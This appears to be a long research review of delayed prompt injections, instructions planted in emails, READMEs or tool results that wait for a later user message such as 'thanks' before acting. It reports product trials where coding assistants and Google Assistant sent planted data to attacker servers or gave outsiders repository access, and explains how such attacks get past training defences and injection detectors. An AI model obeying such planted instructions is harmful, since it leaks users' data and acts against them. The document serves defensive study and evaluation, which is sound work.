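The training stopped every immediate injection and kept the delayed ones from acting early, but it lowered their success rate in the second turn only from 17.1 to 11.8 percent. The true figure is probably 2 or 3 points higher, because some conversations exceeded the model's context limit and produced empty replies, which counted as failed attacks.

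The paper's explanation is that by the second turn the planted text has moved from the untrusted data into the trusted conversation history. This isn't quite right if the application resends the transcript in the usual way, because the document is still marked as a tool result. The difference is that the newest message now comes from the user. SecAlign's training examples contained only one turn, so the model had learned to ignore instructions in a tool result it had just received, but had not been trained on real user messages that seemed to activate an earlier instruction.

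The researchers then trained the model further on 1,200 examples of two-turn attacks, leaving out the triggers "thanks", "bye", "ok" and "sure" to test whether it could handle unfamiliar ones. The success rate for delayed injections fell to 9.6 percent after 50 training steps but rose to 10.4 percent after 150. The 9.6 percent figure is slightly optimistic because the researchers picked the best of three versions by its score on the test. A single short training run doesn't show that training can't solve the problem, but 1,200 well-chosen examples might have been expected to lower the success rate further.

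In the table's first row, immediate injections succeeded 18.7 percent of the time on the unprotected Llama-3.3-70B, and delayed ones 27.5 percent. The gap was much larger in the main experiment, where only 0.1 percent of immediate injections succeeded on Llama-3.1-70B, an earlier model of the same size. Either the newer model is far more susceptible to injections, or a change in the test, such as how it presented tool results, had a large effect. If the test caused the difference, some of the very low scores for immediate injections in the main experiment might not carry over to other software.

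### Trials on nine products

The researchers also tried 30 delayed and 30 immediate injections on each of nine commercial products in August 2026. Eight were coding assistants. For these, the researchers put the injection in the README, the file that introduces a software project. The user told the assistant to download the project and read its files, then sent a follow-up message containing the trigger. The attack succeeded if data the researchers had planted reached a server they controlled.

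The ninth product was Google Assistant. The harmful actions resembled those in the calendar study: operating home devices, locating the user, deleting events and streaming video. Google Assistant still followed half of the delayed instructions nine months after Google told SafeBreach that it had stopped such tool calls.

The intervals in the last column are 95 percent intervals for the delayed rate, worked out from the number of successes in 30 trials.

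| Product | Model | Immediate | Delayed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3% | 83% | 66–93% |
| GitHub Copilot | MAI Code-1-Flash | 0% | 70% | 52–83% |
| Devin | SWE 1.6 | 0% | 57% | 39–73% |
| Kiro | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0% | 57% | 39–73% |
| Cursor | Composer 2.5 Fast | 0% | 53% | 36–70% |
| Qwen Code | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0% | 53% | 36–70% |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 50% | 33–67% |
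| Google Assistant | Not stated | 0% | 50% | 33–67% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 43% | 27–61% |

In total, 155 of 270 delayed injections succeeded, compared with one of 270 immediate injections. Thirty trials are enough to show a difference that large, but too few to rank the products, except those with the highest and lowest success rates. Szczepaniak and colleagues call the results feasibility estimates.

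The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Most are small, fast versions, and the researchers ran at least two at a low reasoning setting. Someone who pays for a coding assistant may well use a larger model. The paper also doesn't report what happened with permission prompts. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI normally ask before they run a command, and a user who has just said "thanks" might be surprised by a request to send a file to an unknown server. If the researchers switched the prompts off or approved them all, the results apply to people who do the same, and Anthropic's figures on approvals suggest there are many of them.

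The delayed rates are much higher here than in the main experiment, but the results aren't comparable. The product tests used different models, different injections and a different kind of document, and coding assistants normally find instructions in a README.

Nobody outside the group can repeat these trials yet, because the researchers are withholding the data and the details of each attack until the affected companies have had time to respond. They were still notifying those companies when they released the preprint.

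### Stronger immediate injections

An immediate injection that simply demands a harmful action is a weak baseline for judging delayed ones. According to the paper's limitations section, a stronger baseline could narrow the gap in the product trials. There is some evidence that wording matters. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), GPT-4o-mini obeyed 5 of 20 immediate injections that used a neutral tone and 15 of 20 that told it that it had entered a special mode. Rashidi compared each wording only with an authoritative one, which succeeded 12 times, and found no significant differences. A direct comparison of the neutral and special-mode wordings would show a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004).

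The live tests in *LivePI* used larger and newer models, among them GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its immediate injections were also better disguised. Some put the harmful action at the end of an ordinary to-do list, and others included a fake record of people approving it. Across five models, between 10.7 and 29.6 percent of the 169 attacks succeeded. Fifteen of the 169 were messages in group chats, and all fifteen succeeded on every model. Without them, the range is roughly 2 to 23 percent.

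So a well-written immediate injection can succeed far more often than the 0 to 3 percent seen in the product trials, at least on some models. On others it hardly works, and there delaying the instruction probably does help. Claude Haiku 4.5 may be one of these. It obeyed none of Rashidi's immediate injections either, though partly because it often answered without calling any tools.

### A second matched test

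In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) independently made a similar comparison on mostly newer models. They planted an instruction in one request and triggered it with a later one, using ordinary tasks rather than closing messages as triggers. They used fixed rules to check the details of each call, such as whether an email went to the attacker's address. This test was stricter than Szczepaniak and colleagues'. Each percentage below is based on 162 cases.

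| Model | Immediate | Delayed, same conversation | Delayed, through memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.9% | 74.1% | 21.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.1% | 42.0% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.1% | 37.7% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 3.1% | 13.0% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 3.7% | 13.0% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Mean | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% |

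Delay again helped the attacker on average, but it raised the success rate about threefold instead of sevenfold. GPT-5.4 had the most encouraging result in either study, because it was the only model that resisted delayed instructions in the same conversation better than immediate ones. However, when an assistant built on GPT-5.4 saved the instruction to long-term memory, the attack succeeded about a third of the time, so the defence that worked within a conversation evidently didn't extend to stored notes.

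This comparison is less controlled. The immediate injections had only one turn. Li and colleagues also wrote a separate template for each kind of attack, so wording may account for part of the difference. In these tests, another language model simulated the tools. In a smaller test with working files, databases and web requests, delayed instructions succeeded 46 percent of the time with Qwen3.5-Plus and 18 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2. These figures are averages over instructions that stayed in the conversation, in memory or in saved procedures.

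The researchers also tested planted instructions that made the assistant ask the user for a missing detail and then misuse the answer. These succeeded 0.5 percent of the time when the whole attack had to happen within one request, and 25.7 percent of the time when the instruction was set to take effect on a later request in the same conversation. In one case, a user asked about coffee shops, and the assistant first asked for the name of a private code repository, gave an outsider access to it, and then listed the coffee shops. The simulated user always cooperated, but a real user might question such an unrelated request.

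Neither study shows how long a planted condition lasts in a chat. Szczepaniak and colleagues stopped after two turns and left longer sessions to future work, since the application might drop or summarise the text, or the conversation might move on. Li and colleagues ran conversations of up to 20 requests, and success fell from 62.7 to 40.7 percent, but they tested only false facts, such as a wrong product number that the assistant would later use. A false fact can do damage whenever its subject comes up, but a planted condition works only if its trigger also stays intact, so it might stop working sooner.

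### What system cards measure

Most of the models in these experiments are older or smaller than the ones companies now promote. The main public evidence on the leading models is in system cards, the reports companies publish with a new model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 groups its prompt injection tests by setting (coding, computer use and web browsing) and uses attackers that adapt to the model's defences. Its multi-turn results are in a separate chapter on users who ask for harmful content. According to *LivePI*, the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports adaptive attacks in the same three settings, plus a benchmark drawn from a public attack competition.

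The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results from a broader benchmark, in which attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time, compared with 16.5 percent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These attempts are separate tries at an attack, not messages in one conversation, so a model could score well on this measure and still obey an instruction that waits for the user to say "thanks".

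According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has a single section on prompt injection, which covers known attacks that arrive through connectors, the links between the model and services such as a mailbox. Most known attacks act immediately rather than waiting for the user's next message.

None of these published figures measures how often injections succeed when they act after a second message from the user. An adaptive attacker might discover delayed wording on its own, but only if the test continues the conversation after the model's first answer. The headings in Anthropic's card don't show whether its tests do this.

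The gap matters because models improve quickly at resisting the attacks that companies train them to resist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes an attack with forged reasoning that succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1. After OpenAI used such attacks in training, the attack succeeded less than 10 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, by the company's own measurements. Adding delayed injections to the existing tests would take little work. After each failed attack, the tester would send "thanks" and check which tools the model calls.

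## Detecting planted conditions before the model reads them, September 2026

When an assistant fetches an email containing a delayed injection, the software can identify the text as coming from outside, and the text contains the whole planted condition, both trigger and action. The condition is harder to recognise as outside text once the assistant has repeated it in a reply. Szczepaniak and colleagues therefore argue that a defence must check retrieved text before it enters the model's context.

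A label that marks content as untrusted across turns can stop the later tool call, so detecting the planted condition before the model reads it isn't strictly necessary. But a good detector would interrupt the user less often than a label, because it would raise an alarm only over malicious emails. Google relied on a classifier of this kind to address the attacks SafeBreach reported. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested three published detectors on delayed injections and built a fourth, DeFuse.

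### What the published detectors look for

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a small language model that estimates the probability that a passage contains an attack. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) explain in *LlamaFirewall* that the first version was meant to catch any attempt to change an assistant's goal, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted. They narrowed the second version to explicit tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. A polite sentence about what to do when the user says thanks contains no such trick, so Prompt Guard 2 could well miss it. On the AgentDojo benchmark, using its standard injection, which is meant to take effect immediately, Prompt Guard 2 cut the attack success rate from 17.6 to 7.5 percent, but they warn that the benchmark covers a narrow class of attacks.

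PIGuard is a similar small model whose developers focused on false alarms. Li and Liu (2024) describe the method under an earlier name in *InjecGuard*. They wrote harmless sentences containing words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore", and found that several open-source detectors classified fewer than 60 percent of them correctly, when guessing would get 50. To find the words that triggered false alarms in their own detector, they fed it every word and word piece in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so any word it flagged showed a bias. To correct this bias, they had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences using the flagged words and added the sentences to the training data.

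*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) detects injections using the internal activations of a larger model. It relies on the observation that a model trained to follow instructions represents text differently when the text contains an instruction. PIShield passes the text through such a model and applies a linear classifier to one layer's activations at the last token. On the researchers' own benchmarks, it flagged 0.5 percent of harmless texts and missed 1.4 percent of attacks. Two of those benchmarks used a conditional instruction to give a wrong answer when asked a particular question, and PIShield missed at most 2 percent of these attacks. Its weakness is that harmless text, such as a recipe or a colleague's request, can also contain instructions.

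### Static documents and live traffic

Szczepaniak and colleagues first measured how many delayed injections each detector caught in a fixed set of documents, with the threshold set to flag 1 percent of the harmless ones. They then ran each detector on tool results recorded during two-turn attacks on an undefended Llama-3.3-70B in AgentDojo, with a threshold meant to give the same false-positive rate.

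| Detector | Caught in documents, as released | Attack success, as released | Caught in documents, retrained | Attack success, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.3% | – | 34.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% | 22.7% | 87.8% | 7.5% |
| PIGuard | 40.5% | 31.7% | 89.5% | 8.1% |
| PIShield | 13.4% | 9.7% | 99.2% | 29.2% |

(The undefended rate is higher than the 27.5 percent reported earlier for the same model because the researchers left out conversations that had exceeded its context limit.)

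The detectors didn't run during the attacks. The researchers counted an attack as stopped if a detector flagged any tool result in that conversation. This fairly simulates software that ends the conversation at the first alarm, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary tasks the user would lose. It also counts an attack as stopped when the detector flagged a harmless tool result and missed the malicious one.

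As released, PIShield was the worst detector on documents and the best on live traffic. The likely reason is that many of the harmless documents came from collections of chatbot instructions, which are what PIShield detects. At its default threshold, it flagged 97.6 percent of the harmless texts from one such collection and none from Wikipedia. The researchers had to set a very high threshold to bring false alarms down to 1 percent across the whole mixture, and most attacks scored below that threshold. The tool results in AgentDojo are mostly structured records, such as emails and bookings, which probably contain fewer harmless instructions.

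PIGuard had the opposite problem. It caught 40.5 percent of delayed injections in documents but only 1.2 percent of malicious tool results, so it left attack success almost unchanged. A developer who chose between these two detectors by their document scores would have picked the one that was worse at stopping attacks.

The paper contradicts itself about how many malicious tool results PIShield caught. One passage says that none of the three released detectors caught more than 18.8 percent at a 1 percent false-positive rate, but the detailed results give 56.6 percent for PIShield. The higher figure is more plausible because PIShield stopped about 72 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which would be hard if it missed four in five malicious tool results.

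Some of the failures were due to thresholds. Prompt Guard 2 usually gave delayed injections higher scores than harmless documents, but at its default threshold it caught only 16.5 percent of them. Lowering the threshold raised this to the 52.7 percent in the table. A developer can lower a threshold only so far, since catching every delayed injection with PIGuard would have meant flagging 91.6 percent of harmless documents.

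### Retraining on delayed examples

None of the three detectors had been trained with delayed injections in mind. Szczepaniak and colleagues retrained them on about 32,000 documents. Half were malicious, split equally between delayed and immediate injections. In an earlier version of this dataset, the malicious examples were bare sentences of about 20 words and the harmless ones were documents of about 120 words, so a detector could score almost perfectly by learning that short texts were attacks. The researchers therefore put each injection in the middle of a harmless document.

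After retraining, Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard each cut attack success by more than three quarters compared with no defence. Their design had not changed, which is good evidence that they had failed before mainly because they lacked relevant training examples.

The researchers attribute PIShield's apparently worse performance to a mismatch in their own test. They retrained it on texts cut to 256 tokens, then applied it to texts of up to 4,096 tokens. They consider the released version's figure of 9.7 percent more reliable.

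Retraining also unintentionally taught Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard to associate Wikipedia text with injections. After three passes through the training data, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 47 percent of harmless Wikipedia passages at its default threshold, and PIGuard flagged 39 percent. On every other kind of document, Prompt Guard 2's false-positive rate was at most 3 percent. After only one pass, Prompt Guard 2 flagged no harmless Wikipedia passages, but it caught only a third of the delayed injections hidden in Wikipedia text. Its overall score was slightly lower than the final version's, so a developer who looked only at overall scores would have chosen the version that often flags harmless Wikipedia text. PIShield, which has only 4,097 trainable parameters, didn't learn this association.

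The same generator produced the live attacks and the training examples. It builds sentences from 32 templates, ten conditional words or phrases and 24 triggers. The researchers say the gains apply only to injections like those in the training data.

### DeFuse and its 15-word windows

A planted condition may take up one sentence of a long email, and a detector that gives the whole email a single score can overlook it. DeFuse scores short passages instead:

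1. The software divides the text into windows of 15 words. Each window starts five words after the previous one, so neighbouring windows overlap.
2. FastText, a method that represents text by its words and parts of words, converts each window to a list of 384 numbers.
3. A linear classifier gives each window a score.
4. The software keeps the highest score as the score for the whole document, and raises an alarm if it exceeds the threshold.

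The highest-scoring window also shows where the suspicious sentence is, so the software could remove that passage and keep the rest.

DeFuse took 1.16 milliseconds per document on a laptop, compared with 31 for Prompt Guard 2, 43 for PIGuard and 139 for PIShield. PIShield reads a model's activations, so it would take less than a millisecond if the assistant ran on that same model, which has to process the text anyway. All of these times are short compared with the time a large model takes to write an answer, so accuracy matters more than speed for most assistants.

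Keeping the highest score has a cost in long documents, where one bad window is enough for a false alarm. If a harmless window has probability $p$ of exceeding the threshold and a document has $N$ windows, the chance of a false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

A 2,000-word document has about 400 windows. With $p = 0.01$ and $N = 402$, the result is

$$1-0.99^{402}\approx 0.98$$

A detector that wrongly flags one window in a hundred will flag almost every long document. It will also wrongly flag about 17 percent of 100-word emails, which have 18 windows each.

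The formula assumes that errors in different windows are independent. Neighbouring windows share ten words, so their errors probably occur together more often, which would make the true rate for a given $p$ somewhat lower. The measured rate still rose with text length. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, DeFuse flagged 6 percent of harmless 20-word texts, 31 percent of 100-word texts and all of the 2,000-word texts.

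The remedy is to make the threshold depend on length. To keep the false-positive rate for a document at $\alpha$, the rate for each window has to be

$$\alpha_{\text{window}} = 1-(1-\alpha)^{1/N}$$

For $\alpha = 5$ percent and 402 windows, the threshold may flag about 0.013 percent of harmless windows, or one in 7,800. A stricter threshold could let injections in long documents go undetected, but DeFuse separated injections from harmless text well enough to prevent this. Among 2,000-word documents, it caught 96.8 percent of the injections at a threshold that flagged none of the 500 harmless documents.

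A threshold that ignores document length doesn't work well outside the documents used to set it. The researchers set one to flag 5 percent of harmless emails from a public dataset of mail from Enron, an energy company. On full-length documents, the same threshold flagged 46 percent of harmless Wikipedia articles and 84 percent of government reports. On 100-word excerpts from unfamiliar sources, it flagged 5.5 to 8.5 percent.

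### Two settings, two very different results

On live traffic, DeFuse reduced attack success from 34.3 to 3.0 percent at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. When the researchers aimed for a false-positive rate of 1 percent, attack success was 25.8 percent.

Protection drops so steeply because 4.5 percent of the harmless tool results received scores of 0.9999 or higher, almost the maximum. No threshold could separate these finely enough to give a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The nearest stricter threshold flagged only 0.1 percent of harmless results, but it also missed most of the attacks.

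The 3.0 percent therefore isn't directly comparable with the 7.5 percent for the retrained Prompt Guard 2, which had a false-positive rate of about 1 percent. Szczepaniak and colleagues don't report how the other retrained detectors would do at a 5 percent false-positive rate. At the stricter setting, both Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard did much better than DeFuse.

A 5 percent false-positive rate may also be more than users will accept. If an assistant checks 20 harmless emails separately, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent. Users might tolerate a false alarm that removes one sentence from a summary, but they would soon turn the detector off if false alarms blocked whole summaries.

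### Passing on only the data the task needs

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, January 2026) proposed a different kind of screening. Before a tool call, its ParseData module prompts the model to specify the information it expects, the format, and the limits on it. After the call, the model extracts only that information from the result. If the task needs a person's email address, the assistant receives only the address, not the comments field where an attacker might have written an instruction.

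This could also work against delayed injections, because a date or an address is too short to contain a condition. But when the user wants a summary of an email, the assistant needs the whole text, just as Gemini needed the event titles in the calendar attacks.

For long texts, Yu and colleagues added a module called CheckTool, which shows the tool result to the model and checks whether the model requests a tool call. If it does, the model removes the words that caused the request, or the software rejects the result. Otherwise, the text passes as safe. A delayed injection could pass this test for the same reason it could get past MELON. The user hasn't yet said "thanks", so a model that follows the condition correctly won't request a tool call.

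Yu and colleagues tested only immediate injections. On three models, the two modules together cut the success rate of the strongest of these attacks from 22–30 percent to at most 0.5 percent. But Qwen3-32B completed only 45.4 or 37.1 percent of harmless tasks with the defence, depending on the order of the modules, compared with 83.5 percent without it. Some of this drop occurred because CheckTool removed normal text that it mistook for a trigger. With ParseData alone, the model completed 63.9 percent, so a developer might use ParseData for short, structured data and a different defence for emails.

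The method also doesn't stop false data that is in the right format. If a planted note lists an attacker's address as a doctor's, ParseData will extract the address as requested.

### Attackers who change their wording

The main objection to all of these detectors is that attackers can keep rewriting an injection until a detector misses it. Szczepaniak and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested DeFuse against an attacker who does this.

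Their nearest experiment tested DeFuse on unfamiliar wording. The researchers divided the templates, conditional words, triggers and harmful requests into two groups, trained DeFuse on one and tested it on the other. With more natural phrasing and the injection in the middle of a 100-word text, DeFuse caught 88.0 percent of injections at a false-positive rate of 4.7 percent, which shows that it learned more than a list of sentences. But the researchers divided the wording at random, whereas an attacker would look for the 12 percent that gets through. If each new wording had an independent 12 percent chance of escaping detection, an attacker who tried ten would have a 72 percent chance ($1-0.88^{10}$) of finding at least one that worked.

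Zou and colleagues tested PIShield against an adaptive attacker with full access to both the detector and the model. An algorithm altered each immediate injection over 100 rounds to try to lower PIShield's score while still making the model obey. PIShield missed between 0 and 2 percent of these injections. The researchers suggest that the two aims conflict, because text that makes a model obey will also look like an instruction in the model's activations. This is a plausible advantage over detectors based on wording, but a better algorithm may still evade PIShield.

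Other research gives reason to doubt such results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites earlier work in which attackers got past 12 defences, using methods that included automated optimisation and human-guided search, and another study in which they got past all eight of the indirect prompt injection defences tested. It also reports that attackers had evaded detectors that look for a change of task in a model's activations. PIShield relies on activations too, though it looks for something different in them.

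Detectors can be useful even if attackers can evade them. They stop careless attacks and copies of known ones, and they make attackers do more work. However, a low attack success rate on a fixed set of sentences does not measure the risk from an attacker who can test an injection on their own account before sending it.

### Combining detectors with model training

Szczepaniak and colleagues' strongest argument for detectors is that they complement training. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against SecAlign, the training method described earlier, and against the two retrained detectors.

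| Defence | Immediate injections | Delayed injections |
|---|---|---|
| SecAlign, as released | 0.0% | 11.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, retrained | 12.9% | 7.5% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 8.0% | 8.1% |

The detectors did better than SecAlign on delayed injections and worse on immediate ones. The researchers explain that the conditional wording that gets an instruction past a model trained with SecAlign also makes the sentence longer and more distinctive, so a detector can find it more easily. If an attacker drops the condition to avoid the detector, the injection becomes immediate and the trained model ignores it.

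They didn't test the combination. If the detector missed the same share of the attacks that beat SecAlign as it did of attacks on the undefended model, the remaining success rate would be about

$$11.8\% \times \frac{7.5}{34.3} \approx 2.6\%$$

Even then, the true figure would probably be a little higher, because the 11.8 percent is slightly too low. It could be much higher if the wordings that work best on the trained model are also the hardest to detect.

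Chennabasappa and colleagues tested Prompt Guard 2 together with AlignmentCheck, a larger model that compares each of the assistant's actions with the user's goal. On AgentDojo's immediate injections, the pair reduced attack success from 17.6 to 1.75 percent, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 47.7 to 42.7 percent. Pairing a detector with a check on actions also makes sense against delayed injections, because the check can run again after the user's "thanks", when the detector has already let the email through.
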